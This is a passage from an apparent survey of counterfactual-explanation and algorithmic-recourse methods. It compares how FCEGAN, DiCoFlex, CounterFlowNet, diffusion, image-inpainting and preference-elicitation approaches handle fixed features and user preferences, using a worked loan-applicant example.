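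At the end, the program resets every fixed feature to its original value, as template-guided gradient search does after each move. The reset alone keeps debt at 20, but because of the template, the generator has also learned to get approval by changing the other features. The program then queries the model on each result and reports the share that are valid, because a single pass through a network does not guarantee approval.

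The classifier loss requires access to the model during training. If a lender buys its model from a vendor who doesn't give this access, FCEGAN can drop the loss and learn from a file of past predictions. The second discriminator is then the only source of information about what approved cases look like. In the experiments, dropping the loss lowered validity slightly on some datasets.

### What the templates improved

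Hellemans and colleagues tested FCEGAN on four public datasets, covering heart disease risk, diabetes, employee turnover and US incomes. They varied the share of free features and measured how many counterfactuals got the desired prediction. Validity rose as more features became free, with or without templates. Templates raised it further, most of all when few features were free. This is expected, because when few features are free, the program has to undo most of the changes made by a generator that ignores the mask.

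Even with every feature free, the version trained on past predictions clearly outperformed the same network trained without templates. A template with no fixed features contains no information about which features to leave unchanged, so part of the gain must come from something else, perhaps practice on harder cases.

With the higher validity, changes to the free features generally became larger, and the counterfactuals for a given case became more alike. A stronger divergence loss restored some of the variety but lowered validity again. The main comparison used no divergence loss, so it shows how often the generator reaches the desired prediction, but not how close its counterfactuals stay to the applicant's original values.

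Hellemans and colleagues also used only their own baselines, arguing that no existing method can be compared directly with templates. These baselines were their generator without the template or the reset, their gradient search without template guidance, and random values. The reduced generator resembles CounteRGAN but is not the same model. Since 2020, DiCE has let users list the features that may vary. Running it with the same lists would have shown whether FCEGAN outperforms an existing tool and not only a weakened version of itself.

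### DiCoFlex: learning from nearest neighbours

Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, train a different kind of generator, a conditional normalizing flow. A flow is a function g that the program can run in both directions. Run backwards, it turns random noise into a counterfactual, and new noise gives a new counterfactual. Run forwards, it gives the exact probability density of any candidate:

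p(x′ | x, y′, m) = p_Z(g(x′)) · |det J_g(x′)|

Here p_Z is the density of the noise, usually a bell curve, and the last factor corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x′. The function g also depends on the original input x, the desired output y′ and the mask m. Training adjusts g so that good counterfactuals become more probable.

That requires examples of good counterfactuals, which no dataset contains. DiCoFlex uses stored records instead. For each training case it finds the K nearest records that already have the desired prediction, and treats them as the right answers. With 1 for a free feature and 0 for a fixed one (the original paper swaps the two), the distance is

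d(x, x′) = sum of m_j · |x_j − x′_j|^p + α · sum of (1 − m_j) · |x_j − x′_j|^p

where α is a large number that makes differences on fixed features expensive. The exponent p is a second control. At p = 2, large differences count for much more than small ones, while at p = 0.01 almost any difference counts the same, so the nearest records are those that differ on the fewest features. Training samples a new p and a new mask at each step and gives both to the flow, and users can later choose their own.

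The three approved customers from the lender's files show what α does when p = 1, each difference is divided by the width of the feature's range, and debt is fixed. Customer A, who owes 10, is at a distance of 0.58 + 0.5α from the applicant. B and C both owe 20, like the applicant, so their distances stay at 2.00 and 1.67. With α = 10, A moves from nearest to farthest, at 5.58. If K is 2, the flow is trained only on C and B, and debt doesn't change. If K is 3, it is also trained on A, so a third of its examples for this applicant reduce debt, however large α is. The penalty only reorders the existing records, so if an applicant fixes both the loan and the years in the job, which no record on file matches, every example breaks the mask.

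Furman and colleagues compared DiCoFlex with other methods on five datasets, three on credit, one on incomes and one on a bank's marketing calls. DiCoFlex took about 0.12 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 100 cases, while DiCE took over 1,000 seconds. Its validity was 100% on every dataset, but this is weak evidence about the flow, because the procedure drew up to 100 counterfactuals per case and chose ten for their validity.

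### A mask that discourages changes

Furman and colleagues state openly that their mask does not freeze a feature and only makes changes to it less likely. They measured how much less likely on the income data, with four masks that each covered one or two features:

| Feature | Changed without the mask | Changed with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 83.3% | 6.9% |
| Sex | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| Race | 17.0% | 5.2% |
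| Capital gain | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Native country | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| Capital loss | 9.7% | 3.7% |

The reductions are large, especially for age, but about one counterfactual in 14 still changed the person's age. If someone fixed all six features, and each changed independently at these rates, about 23% of the counterfactuals would change at least one of them.

For the three numeric features, the table counts only changes of more than 5% of the feature's range. Smaller changes are probably common, since a flow produces continuous values and will almost never return a debt of exactly 20. In the loan example, 5% of the range is $1,000, so a counterfactual with a debt of 19.1 would be counted as leaving debt unchanged, although resetting it to 20 could undo the approval.

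A lender who used DiCoFlex for hard constraints would therefore have to reset the fixed features and query the model again. DiCoFlex is fast enough to make this tolerable. The program can draw 100 candidates, discard those that changed a fixed category, reset the fixed numeric features in the rest and keep the candidates that are still valid. This works far better than filtering an unconstrained search, because the flow already steers most candidates toward meeting the constraints.

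The flow was trained with only four masks, and the published tests use the same four. The income data has 12 features, which allow 4,095 masks that leave at least one feature free. If a user fixes age and race together, the network receives a mask that was not used in training. It will still return an answer, because it accepts any list of zeros and ones, but nothing in the training ensures that both features stay fixed, and it may change one of them. FCEGAN's random templates reduce this risk but do not remove it when the number of possible masks far exceeds the number seen in training. A direct test would hold back some masks during training and compare the rate of forbidden changes on those masks with the rate on the masks used in training.

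### Enforcing the mask during generation

*CounterFlowNet*, by several of the same researchers, avoids the problem by making the mask a hard rule. The program builds a counterfactual in steps. At each step, a network assigns probabilities to the features, the program draws one, and the network proposes a new value for it. The process ends when the program draws a "stop" action or reaches a limit on the number of changes. Before every draw, the program sets the probability of each fixed feature to zero and scales up the rest. If the probabilities of starting with income, debt, years and loan were 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, fixing debt would change them to 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Debt therefore cannot change, even if the network never trained with that mask. One-way rules work the same way, by blocking values in the forbidden direction.

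The network is trained to generate each counterfactual with probability proportional to its reward. The reward is the product of scores for validity, closeness, plausibility and the number of changes, so it is zero if any score is zero. Blocking features after training distorts these proportions. For example, if debt is blocked, the probability of changing income first still partly reflects candidates that also change debt, which are no longer available. Retraining the network with the mask would avoid this problem.

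Furman and colleagues compared applying the mask without retraining to retraining the network with it, using the income data and three increasingly long lists of constraints. The shortest list fixed sex and race and let age only rise. The longest also fixed native country and marital status and let education only rise. With the longest list, 97% of the counterfactuals were valid without retraining and 99% with it. Diversity was 0.19 and 0.21 respectively, compared with 0.23 when nothing was fixed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so gaps this small may be chance. Retraining seems to improve the results very little, so users who want to try several masks in a row can probably skip it.

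The method cuts continuous features into 64 bins, which brings back some of the discretisation error of grid search. A rule on one feature also does not constrain the features linked to it. In one of the published examples, the counterfactual that turns a 25-year-old unmarried man into a high earner includes changing his family role to "wife" while his sex stays male.

In the 2026 comparison on the same data, CounterFlowNet changed 36% of the continuous features by more than 5% of their range, while DiCoFlex changed 97%. DiCoFlex's counterfactuals were more varied, scoring 0.40 against CounterFlowNet's 0.21. The 97% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the 2025 paper reported 50% for DiCoFlex on the same dataset with the same type of measure.

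Zhang and colleagues enforce the mask in a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic records by removing a little noise at a time. Gradients from the lender's model steer each step towards the desired output. After each step the program combines two records:

x_t ← m ⊙ x_guided + (1 − m) ⊙ x_noisy

At each denoising step, the program takes the free features from the steered record and the fixed ones from the applicant's own data, with noise added to match that step. The network therefore receives increasingly clear versions of the fixed values while it is still generating the free ones, which helps the two parts fit together. At the last step, the program inserts the exact original values of the fixed features. Training doesn't involve the mask, so the same network works with any mask.

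*Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations* tests its method with one preselected feature fixed. Validity stayed at 98% or more on two of four datasets, but fell from 99% to 94% on the credit dataset and from 94% to 86% on the income dataset. On the same two datasets, the validity of C-CHVAE fell from 77% to 52% and from 61% to 55%. Fixing one feature is a mild test, and the paper does not report results with five.

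### Fixed regions of an image

The method of combining records at each step comes from image editing, where the user marks a region of the picture to keep fixed. An image classifier has a feature for every pixel, so fixing thousands of them one by one would be impractical.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that counterfactual images are hard to interpret without such a constraint. In their opening example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by altering its head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered. They therefore look for an image x′ with

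f(x′) = y′ and (1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

where R is 1 inside the region that may change and 0 elsewhere. This is the same condition as for the loan applicant, with pixels as features.

Their program treats the task as inpainting, which means filling a hole in a picture so that it looks natural. It starts from a network that other researchers had trained on pairs of damaged and intact images. The network fills the region gradually, and at each step the classifier's gradient pushes the content towards the target class. Plugged in directly, this gradient is nearly useless, because the classifier never saw half-finished, noisy pictures in its training. The remedy is to estimate what the finished picture would look like from the present state,

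estimate = x_t + σ_t² · ∇ log p(x_t)

and to take the gradient there. In this formula x_t is the unfinished picture, σ_t² measures how much noise it still contains, and the gradient of log p points towards more realistic images. Two further adjustments smooth and rescale the classifier's gradients, which fluctuate a lot. Finally, the process can start from a partly noised version of the original region instead of an empty one, so the counterfactual keeps more of what was there.

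The 2024 experiments used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and three pairs of similar animals. For the region, the program used either the patches that mattered most to the classifier, a random freehand shape in place of a user's drawing, or the outline of the whole animal. The table gives the share of images whose predicted class changed as intended.

| Region free to change | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
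|---|---|---|---|
| Most important patches, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Whole animal, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Even with 80% or more of an image fixed at random, a counterfactual could still be found in roughly 90% of cases or more. A loan applicant who fixes three of four features is much less likely to get one, because even a small region of an image contains many pixels that can change. The high success rates for random shapes may also mean that the classifier's prediction is easy to change by altering details that have little to do with the animal.

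These experiments partly address the question about unfamiliar masks. Sobieski and colleagues found that the inpainting network, which was trained on holes of up to 30% of the image, worked well on larger holes until its performance began to decline at around 40%. This suggests that a generator can handle masks somewhat larger than those it was trained on, but the result concerns the size of one hole, not new combinations of separate features.

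The images also scored as much more realistic than those of earlier methods. Part of this improvement comes from the constraint, because the score compares the counterfactuals with the original images and the constraint leaves most of each image unchanged.

In an example with hand-drawn regions, the classifier labelled a cat as a tiger when the program gave tiger colouring to only its paws or only its snout. Sobieski and colleagues say that region constraints allow causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. The cat example supports the narrower conclusion that either change is enough in that picture. Neither is therefore the only basis for the decision, and the classifier still uses the fixed pixels as context.

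A fixed region can also be used in training the classifier itself. In their 2026 work on models that rely less on protected features, Altmeyer and colleagues protected the top five and bottom five rows of pixels in images of handwritten digits, as they did with age in credit data.

### Fixed segments of a time series

In a time series, such as a heart trace or engine sensor readings, the natural unit to fix is a stretch of time. Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, search for counterfactual series by gradient steps, either on the series itself or on its code in an autoencoder. Their constraints can favour changes at some time points and discourage them at others. One version derives the favoured points from the series being explained, a second uses the same points for all series, a third discourages change everywhere, and a fourth has no constraint. They tested all four on 40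 datasets, with series of 24 to 2,709 points.

These are soft preferences, and in the experiments an importance measure, not a user, picked the favoured points. A doctor who wants the first two seconds of a heart trace left unchanged would need a stricter rule. Masking the gradient is enough when the search changes the series directly, but not when it changes the code, because the decoder rebuilds the whole series from each new code and may shift every point slightly. Copying the original segment back would restore it exactly, but could leave an unrealistic jump where it meets the rest of the trace.

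A 2026 survey, *What-If Explanations Over Time*, lists *Glacier* among the methods that work on codes, and distinguishes these from methods that edit or replace whole segments. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its program learns a structure from the data and uses it to edit as few local segments as possible. The program chooses the segments itself, but a design of this kind should be easy to adapt to a user's wishes, since it would only have to exclude the fixed stretch from the segments it may edit.

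## Soft preferences and how they are learned from users

A mask records only whether a feature may change, but users often prefer some permitted changes to others. An applicant may be willing to pay off some debt if nothing else works, but would much rather earn more or borrow less. A program can account for these preferences by multiplying each feature's part of the distance by a weight. The weights are hard to find because the lender's data do not contain them and most applicants could not state them.

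### Forbidding a change and making it costly

In the loan example with continuous values, put a weight w on debt:

cost = u_income + w · u_debt + u_years + u_loan

Each u is again the change in a feature divided by the width of its range. This is equivalent to the earlier penalty on debt, with w = 1 + μ, so debt requires the smallest weighted change until its weight passes 2.

| Weight on debt | Features fixed | Cheapest counterfactual | Cost |
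|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | debt 9 | 0.55 |
| 1.8 | none | debt 9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | none | income 60, loan 28 | 1.10 |
| 3 | loan, years in job | income 60, debt 19 | 1.15 |
| not needed | debt, loan, years in job | none exists | – |

The advice does not shift gradually as the weight rises. An applicant who finds debt 1.8 times as hard to change as everything else gets the same answer as one with no preference. At a weight of 3, the optimum leaves debt alone, as if the applicant had fixed it. (Other splits between income and the loan cost the same 1.10.)

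The weight and the hard rule give different results only when the applicant cannot get the loan without using savings, as in the last two rows of the table. An applicant with no savings needs the hard rule, because a repayment of $1,000 is as impossible for them as one of $11,000. But if an applicant has savings and would just prefer not to spend them, the hard rule would hide the only way to get the loan.

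### Weights, bounds and rankings

Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, let one applicant state both sorts of wish. Being unable to bring a co-applicant is a hard rule, while hesitating to reduce the loan is a soft one. Their program, UP-AR, asks for three things:

- a score for each continuous free feature, with all the scores adding up to 1
- a lower and an upper bound for each feature
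- a ranking of the categorical features, such as finding a guarantor before a co-applicant

A score is the share of the total distance that the applicant would like a feature to account for, so scores, unlike weights, let applicants ask for a mixture of changes. Suppose the loan applicant fixes debt and gives the loan a score of 0.8 and income a score of 0.2. The matching counterfactual has a loan of 12.4 and an income of 44.4, at a distance of 1.10. A weight of 1.25 on income would instead push the loan down to 10 before changing income, because minimizing a weighted sum uses up the most efficient change first.

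UP-AR builds its answer in small steps. For each feature it divides the score by the cost of one more step, which it measures in percentiles as Ustun and colleagues do, and calls the result z. It then turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / sum of exp(z_j/τ) over all free features j

The program moves feature i one step with probability p_i, in the direction given by the model's gradient. It repeats this until the prediction changes.

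The formula does not preserve the ratio between the scores. If every step costs 1 and τ is 1, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give probabilities of 65% and 35%. With τ at 1/4, they give 92% and 8%. The applicant's split therefore influences the program's choices but is not guaranteed.

UP-AR's second stage removes steps that have become unnecessary. Difficult categorical changes tend to come late, after the first stage has already altered other features. The second stage applies the categorical change from the start and keeps only as many of the other steps as are still needed. In one invented case, the first stage cut a loan from $1,940 to $1,040 and then added a guarantor. With the guarantor in place, a loan of $1,540 was low enough.

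Yetukuri and colleagues show what this does for three applicants with identical features and different wishes:

| | Loan duration | Loan amount | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 30 months | $8,072 | no |
| Integer program, no preferences | 25 months | $5,669 | yes |
| Alice: 0.8 on duration, 0.2 on amount | 20 months | $7,372 | yes |
| Bob: same scores, refuses a guarantor | 10 months | $6,472 | no |
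| Chris: 0.2 on duration, 0.8 on amount | 27 months | $5,272 | yes |

Bob's refusal works like a fixed feature, so he has to change the loan more than Alice does. The table shows that he has to shorten it by twice as many months and borrow $1,600 less, compared with $700 less for Alice.

In the 2023 experiments, Yetukuri and colleagues measured the typical gap between the share of cost people requested for a feature and the share they got. With randomly chosen scores on German credit data, the gap was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for the integer program, which ignores scores. Even with the smaller gap, someone who asks for a split of 80 to 20 could easily receive 61 to 39. For a neural network trained on US incomes, the gap was 0.10, about the same as for five methods that ignore preferences.

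They also asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank that had refused them a loan. Twenty-four wanted to influence the advice by scoring features, 12 wanted several suggestions to choose from, and the other four wanted a single suggestion or something else. The survey had only this question, and none of the respondents used the program. It shows that people like the idea of giving scores, but not that they can give accurate ones.

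Users can also define what counts as a low, medium or high value. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiCE to use these labels, with gradual transitions between them. The program measures the size of a change on this scale and aims to suggest changes that the user would notice. Movement within a single label therefore counts as no change. If the loan applicant calls any debt from 18 to 20 "high", a repayment of $1,000 within that range counts as no change, although it gains a point. An applicant who wants debt left alone would still need a mask.

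In *HARE*, Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025) object to asking people about features at all, because people have to answer before they know what the model will accept. In their example, an applicant has an income of 100 and a credit score of 20, and says that income is easier to change. If the program follows that preference, the applicant has to reach an income of 150. They might well have chosen an income of 110 with a credit score of 25 if the program had shown them that option. Yetukuri and colleagues can reply that the applicant may change their preference scores and run UP-AR again, but this helps only people who suspect that a better option exists.

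### Learning costs from choices

In preference elicitation, users make choices instead of assigning numbers to their preferences. The program shows the user two or more counterfactuals that would all get approved, and the user picks the one they would rather carry out. The program then updates its estimate of how much the user minds each change and searches again.

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, do this with a program called PEAR. It assigns a probability to every possible list of weights. It also assumes that users usually pick the option that is cheapest for them, but sometimes make mistakes. If a user's weights are w, the probability that they choose option i is

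P(i | w) = exp(−λ · C(i, w)) / sum of exp(−λ · C(j, w)) over all options j shown

where C is the cost of an option under those weights, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. After each choice, Bayes' rule gives

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(choice | w)

In the loan example with debt fixed, suppose there are only two possible lists of weights, equally likely at first. In one, income is twice as hard to change as the loan, and in the other, the loan is twice as hard to change as income. The program offers an income of 60 with a loan of 28, or an income of 42 with a loan of 10. If income is harder to change, the first option has a cost of 2.1 and the second has a cost of 1.2. If the loan is harder, the costs are swapped. With λ at 1, an applicant who finds income harder to change picks the smaller loan 71% of the time, and one who finds the loan harder picks it 29% of the time.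 Seeing an applicant choose the smaller loan once therefore raises the probability that income is harder for them from 50% to 71%. A second such choice raises it to 86%, and a third to 94%.

A good question offers options that would appeal to different people. PEAR searches for the set in which the option the user would choose has the lowest expected cost. It adds one option at a time, because finding the best whole set would keep the user waiting.

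The program also lets costs depend on each other. A raise may be easier to get for a manager than for a junior employee, so a promotion can lower the cost of a later raise. The order of the steps matters, and PEAR returns an ordered plan instead of a single end point. In one small example from the paper, two changes have a total cost of 3.5 in one order, and the same formula gives 2.5 for the reverse order.

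De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on US income data and credit data, comparing each plan with the one PEAR would have found had it known the user's true weights. Asking ten questions removed between 55% and 91% of the avoidable effort, depending on the dataset, whether users made mistakes, and whether each question offered two options or four. On the income data, PEAR's plans required 147 units of effort on average, compared with 286 for the search method it builds on, which uses the same weights for everyone.

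*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) keeps a set of possible cost functions without assigning them probabilities. Each answer from the user removes the cost functions that contradict it. In a simple version, the cost is a weighted sum of squared changes, with one weight for income and one for the loan, each between 0 and 1. An applicant who picks the small loan over the high income rules out every pair of weights in which the loan's is larger, which is half of all pairs. The next question should again remove as much as possible whichever way the applicant answers, so the program tries to split the remaining region through the centre of the largest circle that fits inside it. That centre is a weight of 0.71 for income and 0.29 for the loan, so the ideal next question would establish whether income is more than 2.4 times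 as hard to change as the loan.

After the last question, the program looks for a counterfactual that is acceptable even under the worst cost function still in the set. With five questions, its counterfactuals had lower costs than those of an ordinary gradient search on three of four datasets, and about as many were valid. Contradictory answers are a problem, because if a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no cost function remains in the set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing a fraction of the answers to be wrong, but concede that leading solvers cannot handle the resulting optimisation problem.

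HARE, the 2025 method of Kancheti and colleagues, does without a cost function:

1. It takes a counterfactual from any existing search method.
2. It generates varied alternatives around it, leaving immutable features as they are.
3. It moves each alternative towards the applicant until it is only just approved.
4. The user compares two at a time, and the winner meets the next one.
5. The overall winner becomes the starting point for another round.

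The program asks 30 questions by default, in five rounds of six. Kancheti and colleagues contrast this with a rival method that asks each user for more than 300 numerical ratings. In their tests, each simulated user had one ideal counterfactual and always chose whichever option was nearer to it. For one of the starting methods on the income data, the distance to the ideal fell from 0.93 to 0.58. When the program asked all its questions in a single round, the distance fell to 0.69 with 10 questions and 0.67 with 100. On the credit data, a single round reduced the distance from 1.07 to 0.95 with 10 questions, 0.89 with 30 and 0.85 with 100. Ten questions therefore produced nearly all of the single-round gain on the income data and about half on the credit data.

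Fixing features reduces the number of questions, since the program needs no weight for a feature that cannot change. With debt fixed, the loan example has three weights, and only their ratios matter, so the program has two numbers to learn. It also makes sense to ask users directly which features they refuse to change. Comparisons could take many questions to reveal that an applicant will never pay off debt, and PEAR would still give debt a finite weight, so another search might suggest paying it off anyway.

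### Studies with people

PEAR, HARE and the method of Nguyen and colleagues have all been tested on simulated users, as UFCE was. PEAR's simulated users had weights drawn from a mixture of six normal distributions, the same kind of distribution that the program starts from, but real users' weights may not follow it. *T-COL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses language-model agents in place of people and aligns them with real users. Fewer studies ask people to judge counterfactuals, and their samples are small.

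*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) extends DiCE to C-DiCE by adding two kinds of constraint. Four data scientists agreed on the domain-wide constraints, for example that age can only rise and that gaining education takes time. C-DiCE cancels any gradient step that would break one of these. For the personal constraints, participants rated from 1 to 5 how hard each feature would be to change, and C-DiCE multiplies that feature's part of the distance by the rating.

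The first study had 18 participants and used US income data. Each participant saw five cases with ten counterfactuals per case, half from plain DiCE and half from C-DiCE with the domain-wide constraints only. They ranked the ten without knowing which program had produced each one. All 18 gave C-DiCE the better average rank, and a C-DiCE counterfactual ranked first in 64% of cases.

The second study asked 16 other people to do the same with German credit data, and compared domain-wide constraints alone with domain-wide and personal constraints together. Ten of them gave better average ranks to the counterfactuals that also followed their personal ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

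This is weak evidence that personal constraints don't matter. The sample was small, and the two versions often produced identical counterfactuals, which participants could only rank as equal. This can happen when a weight is too small to change the result, as in the loan example, where a weight of 1.8 on debt leaves the advice unchanged. Participants also judged cases from a dataset rather than their own applications, so a poor suggestion had no consequences for them.

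*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether proximity and sparsity predict what people choose. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers answered 20 questions, each showing a rejected loan application and two counterfactuals. One was nearer by ordinary distance, and the other by a distance whose weights the researchers had picked. Participants chose the first in about 64% of cases. They chose the counterfactual with fewer changes in 69%.

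Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so proximity and sparsity carry some information. It is hard to say how much from the pilot, because it included only pairs on which the two distances disagreed. The clearer result is that weights chosen for everyone can predict worse than no weights. One participant preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over reducing the loan, the opposite of what the researchers' weights implied.

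The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. Forty-one people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between two counterfactuals in each of 25 imagined loan refusals. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which gives every feature i a strength β_i such that

P(changing i preferred to changing j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

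and used −β_i as the cost weight. Only differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so somebody has to choose a zero point before the weights can multiply distances.

In the second interview, participants chose between the counterfactual that was nearest by ordinary distance and one that was nearer by their own weights. They picked the second 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 picked it less than half the time. People chose rounded numbers, such as an income of $5,500, about as often as unrounded ones, such as $5,257.29.

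The interviewers also looked for each participant's limits by increasing the change in the preferred option step by step until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, which would have meant finding a new job.

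From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built AWP, a two-stage model of how people choose between counterfactuals. A person first discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of their limits, then picks the one with the lowest personal cost from the rest. Of 369 comparisons in this part of the study, only 32 involved two acceptable options. AWP predicted 27 of those 32 choices (84%), although the researchers acknowledge that they derived the model from the same data. In the other 337 comparisons, at most one option was acceptable, so the limits determined the outcome without any comparison of costs.

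The person sets each of these limits as a range. If the loan applicant fixes debt and will not consider an income above 50, a counterfactual with an income of 60 is useless however low its cost, but an income of 50 with a loan of 18 would be acceptable. Choudhury and colleagues note that people can state such limits directly, and that the search can then treat them as hard constraints. This suggests that the program should ask for limits outright and use comparisons only to learn the weights.

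### Exploring by hand and asking in plain language

Another option is to let users do the searching. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) presents Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool in which people change features and explore how the model decides. It has no preset constraints because it relies on users to know which changes are realistic for them. Users fix a feature by leaving it unchanged, and they need no cost weights because they judge the effort of each change as they make it. Beretta illustrated the tool with examples on standard datasets but did not run a user study.

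People who explore by hand may stop too early. A loan applicant who doesn't want to change their debt might raise income to its limit of 60, see a score of −1, and conclude that they can't get the loan, when asking for $2,000 less would have been enough. A tool of this kind would be safer if it started from a counterfactual already found by a search, or if an exact solver checked for remaining counterfactuals when the user gave up.

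Language models let users state preferences without sliders or scores. *Show Me How* (2025) describes a conversational agent that lets patients and other non-experts question a model of cardiovascular disease and get advice they can act on. The agent's design began with an exploratory study of four participants. In other recent systems with several agents, one agent updates the user's constraints during the conversation, separate modules make the predictions, and a language model writes the replies. Separating these jobs is wise because ordinary code can enforce a mask exactly.

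*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose changes, which the search checks by querying the decision model. The constraints on features arrive as structured data, so the method avoids the hardest step, working out what a person meant. "I'd rather not pay off debt" could become a zero in the mask or a weight of 3. If the loan and years in the job are also fixed, the applicant learns that nothing can be done under the first reading and is advised to repay $1,000 under the second. "I can't take a second job" is also ambiguous, because it rules out one way of earning more but not a raise.

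*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* notes that earlier studies rarely discuss how they collect preferences or encode them for the search. Conversational systems encode preferences out of the applicant's sight, so an applicant can mistake the effect of a misread preference for a fact about the lender's model. The system should show applicants which features it has fixed and which it will only try to avoid changing, and let them correct the list before it searches.

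## How fixed features affect validity

Fixing a feature leaves the model as it was and narrows the set of candidates. To see what this does to validity, take a set S of fixed features and a larger set T that contains all of S. Let V(S) be the set of valid counterfactuals that keep every feature in S at its present value. A counterfactual that keeps every feature in T also keeps every feature in S, so

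V(T) ⊆ V(S), and hence min d(x, x′) over V(T) ≥ min d(x, x′) over V(S)

Fixing more features can remove valid counterfactuals but cannot add any, so the distance to the nearest one cannot decrease. If no valid counterfactual exists with some features fixed, fixing more features cannot produce one. This holds for any model and any distance function, as long as the other constraints stay the same.

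An approximate search can appear to break this rule. After the user fixes another feature, the search has fewer combinations to try, so it may return a nearer counterfactual than before. That counterfactual was also available in the earlier run, but the search missed it.

The loan example has 16 possible sets of fixed features, including the empty one:

| Fixed | Nearest counterfactual | Distance |
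|---|---|---|
| any set without debt | debt 9 | 0.55 |
| debt, with or without years in job | income 60, loan 28 | 1.10 |
| debt and loan | income 60, years 2.5 | 1.17 |
| debt and income | loan 10, years 2.5 | 1.17 |
| debt and at least two others | none | – |

Which features a user fixes matters more than how many. An applicant can fix income, years in the job and the loan without increasing the distance to the counterfactual, but fixing debt alone doubles it.

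### A test for linear models

For a linear model, a short sum settles whether a counterfactual exists. If feature j has weight w_j and may range from L_j to U_j, the most it can add to the score is

g_j = max(w_j · (U_j − x_j), w_j · (L_j − x_j))

and a valid counterfactual exists exactly when

present score + sum of g_j over the free features ≥ threshold

This is the condition in Ustun and colleagues' integer program that the changes must make up the missing points, applied with every free feature at its better limit. In the loan example, income can add at most 10 points, debt 20, years in the job 6 and the loan 10. These total 46 and the applicant needs 11, so the applicant can fix any features whose gains add up to 35 or less. Fixing debt and the loan gives up 30 points. Fixing years in the job as well gives up 36, and the prediction can no longer change, because income is the only free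 feature left and adds at most 10 of the 11 points needed.

Ustun and colleagues also show that if people can change every feature a linear model uses, and the model does not refuse everyone, then everyone has a route to approval. A single immutable feature can remove this guarantee, even for the most accurate model possible. In their example, applicants have d yes-or-no features, and the chance of repayment rises with each "yes" but exceeds one half only when all d are "yes". The most accurate classifier approves only applicants who meet that condition, so anyone with a "no" on an immutable feature stays refused.

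The sum assumes that features can move independently. When rules link them, the test can pass even though no counterfactual exists. Failing it still proves that none exists, because the rules can only remove candidates. Suppose the loan applicant fixes debt and the loan, and can earn more than 45 only by changing jobs, which resets years in the job to zero. The test passes, with 16 points available, but there is no counterfactual, because staying in the job adds at most 8.5 points and moving to one that pays 60 adds 10 but loses 4, for a net gain of 6.

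### Answers, proofs and failed searches

A search may return a counterfactual that is valid and obeys the constraints, prove that none exists, or stop without doing either. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate outputs: yes, no, and an abstention. A "no" requires the program to rule out every permitted candidate. Gradient, evolutionary and generative searches cannot do this, so an empty result from them is an abstention, even if the software reports that no counterfactual exists.

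The success rate of such a search therefore falls both when a person has no counterfactual and when the program misses one that exists. FCEGAN's validity fell as fewer features were free, and UFCE succeeded less often when the ranges were narrow, but neither result distinguishes between these two causes.

Kothari and colleagues name two ways a search can fail. A loophole is an answer that breaks a constraint. In the job-change example, a program that checks each range separately would recommend an income of 60 with 2.5 years in the job, which the applicant can't have together. A blindspot is a failure to return an answer when one exists. When the applicant fixed the loan and years in the job, the lookup among the lender's three approved customers found no answer, although paying off debt would have been one.

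Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots. With a blindspot, the user at least knows that the program found nothing. A loophole looks like ordinary advice, so an applicant may spend a year working towards a change that turns out to be impossible.

### Reachable sets

To get a definite yes or no for any model, Kothari and colleagues list every point that a person could reach. If A(x) is the set of permitted changes, the reachable set is

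R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}

The program then queries the model on each point. If any point is approved, a counterfactual exists. If none is approved and the list is complete, the prediction is fixed. If the list is incomplete, finding no approvals doesn't rule out a counterfactual, because a missing point might be approved.

An integer program builds the list with the same loop that produces flipsets, except that each added constraint rules out one exact change rather than a whole combination of features. Unlike the integer program for the linear model, this one contains only the rules about the person's features and not the lender's model, so it works equally well for a neural network or a forest, as long as the features take a finite number of values.

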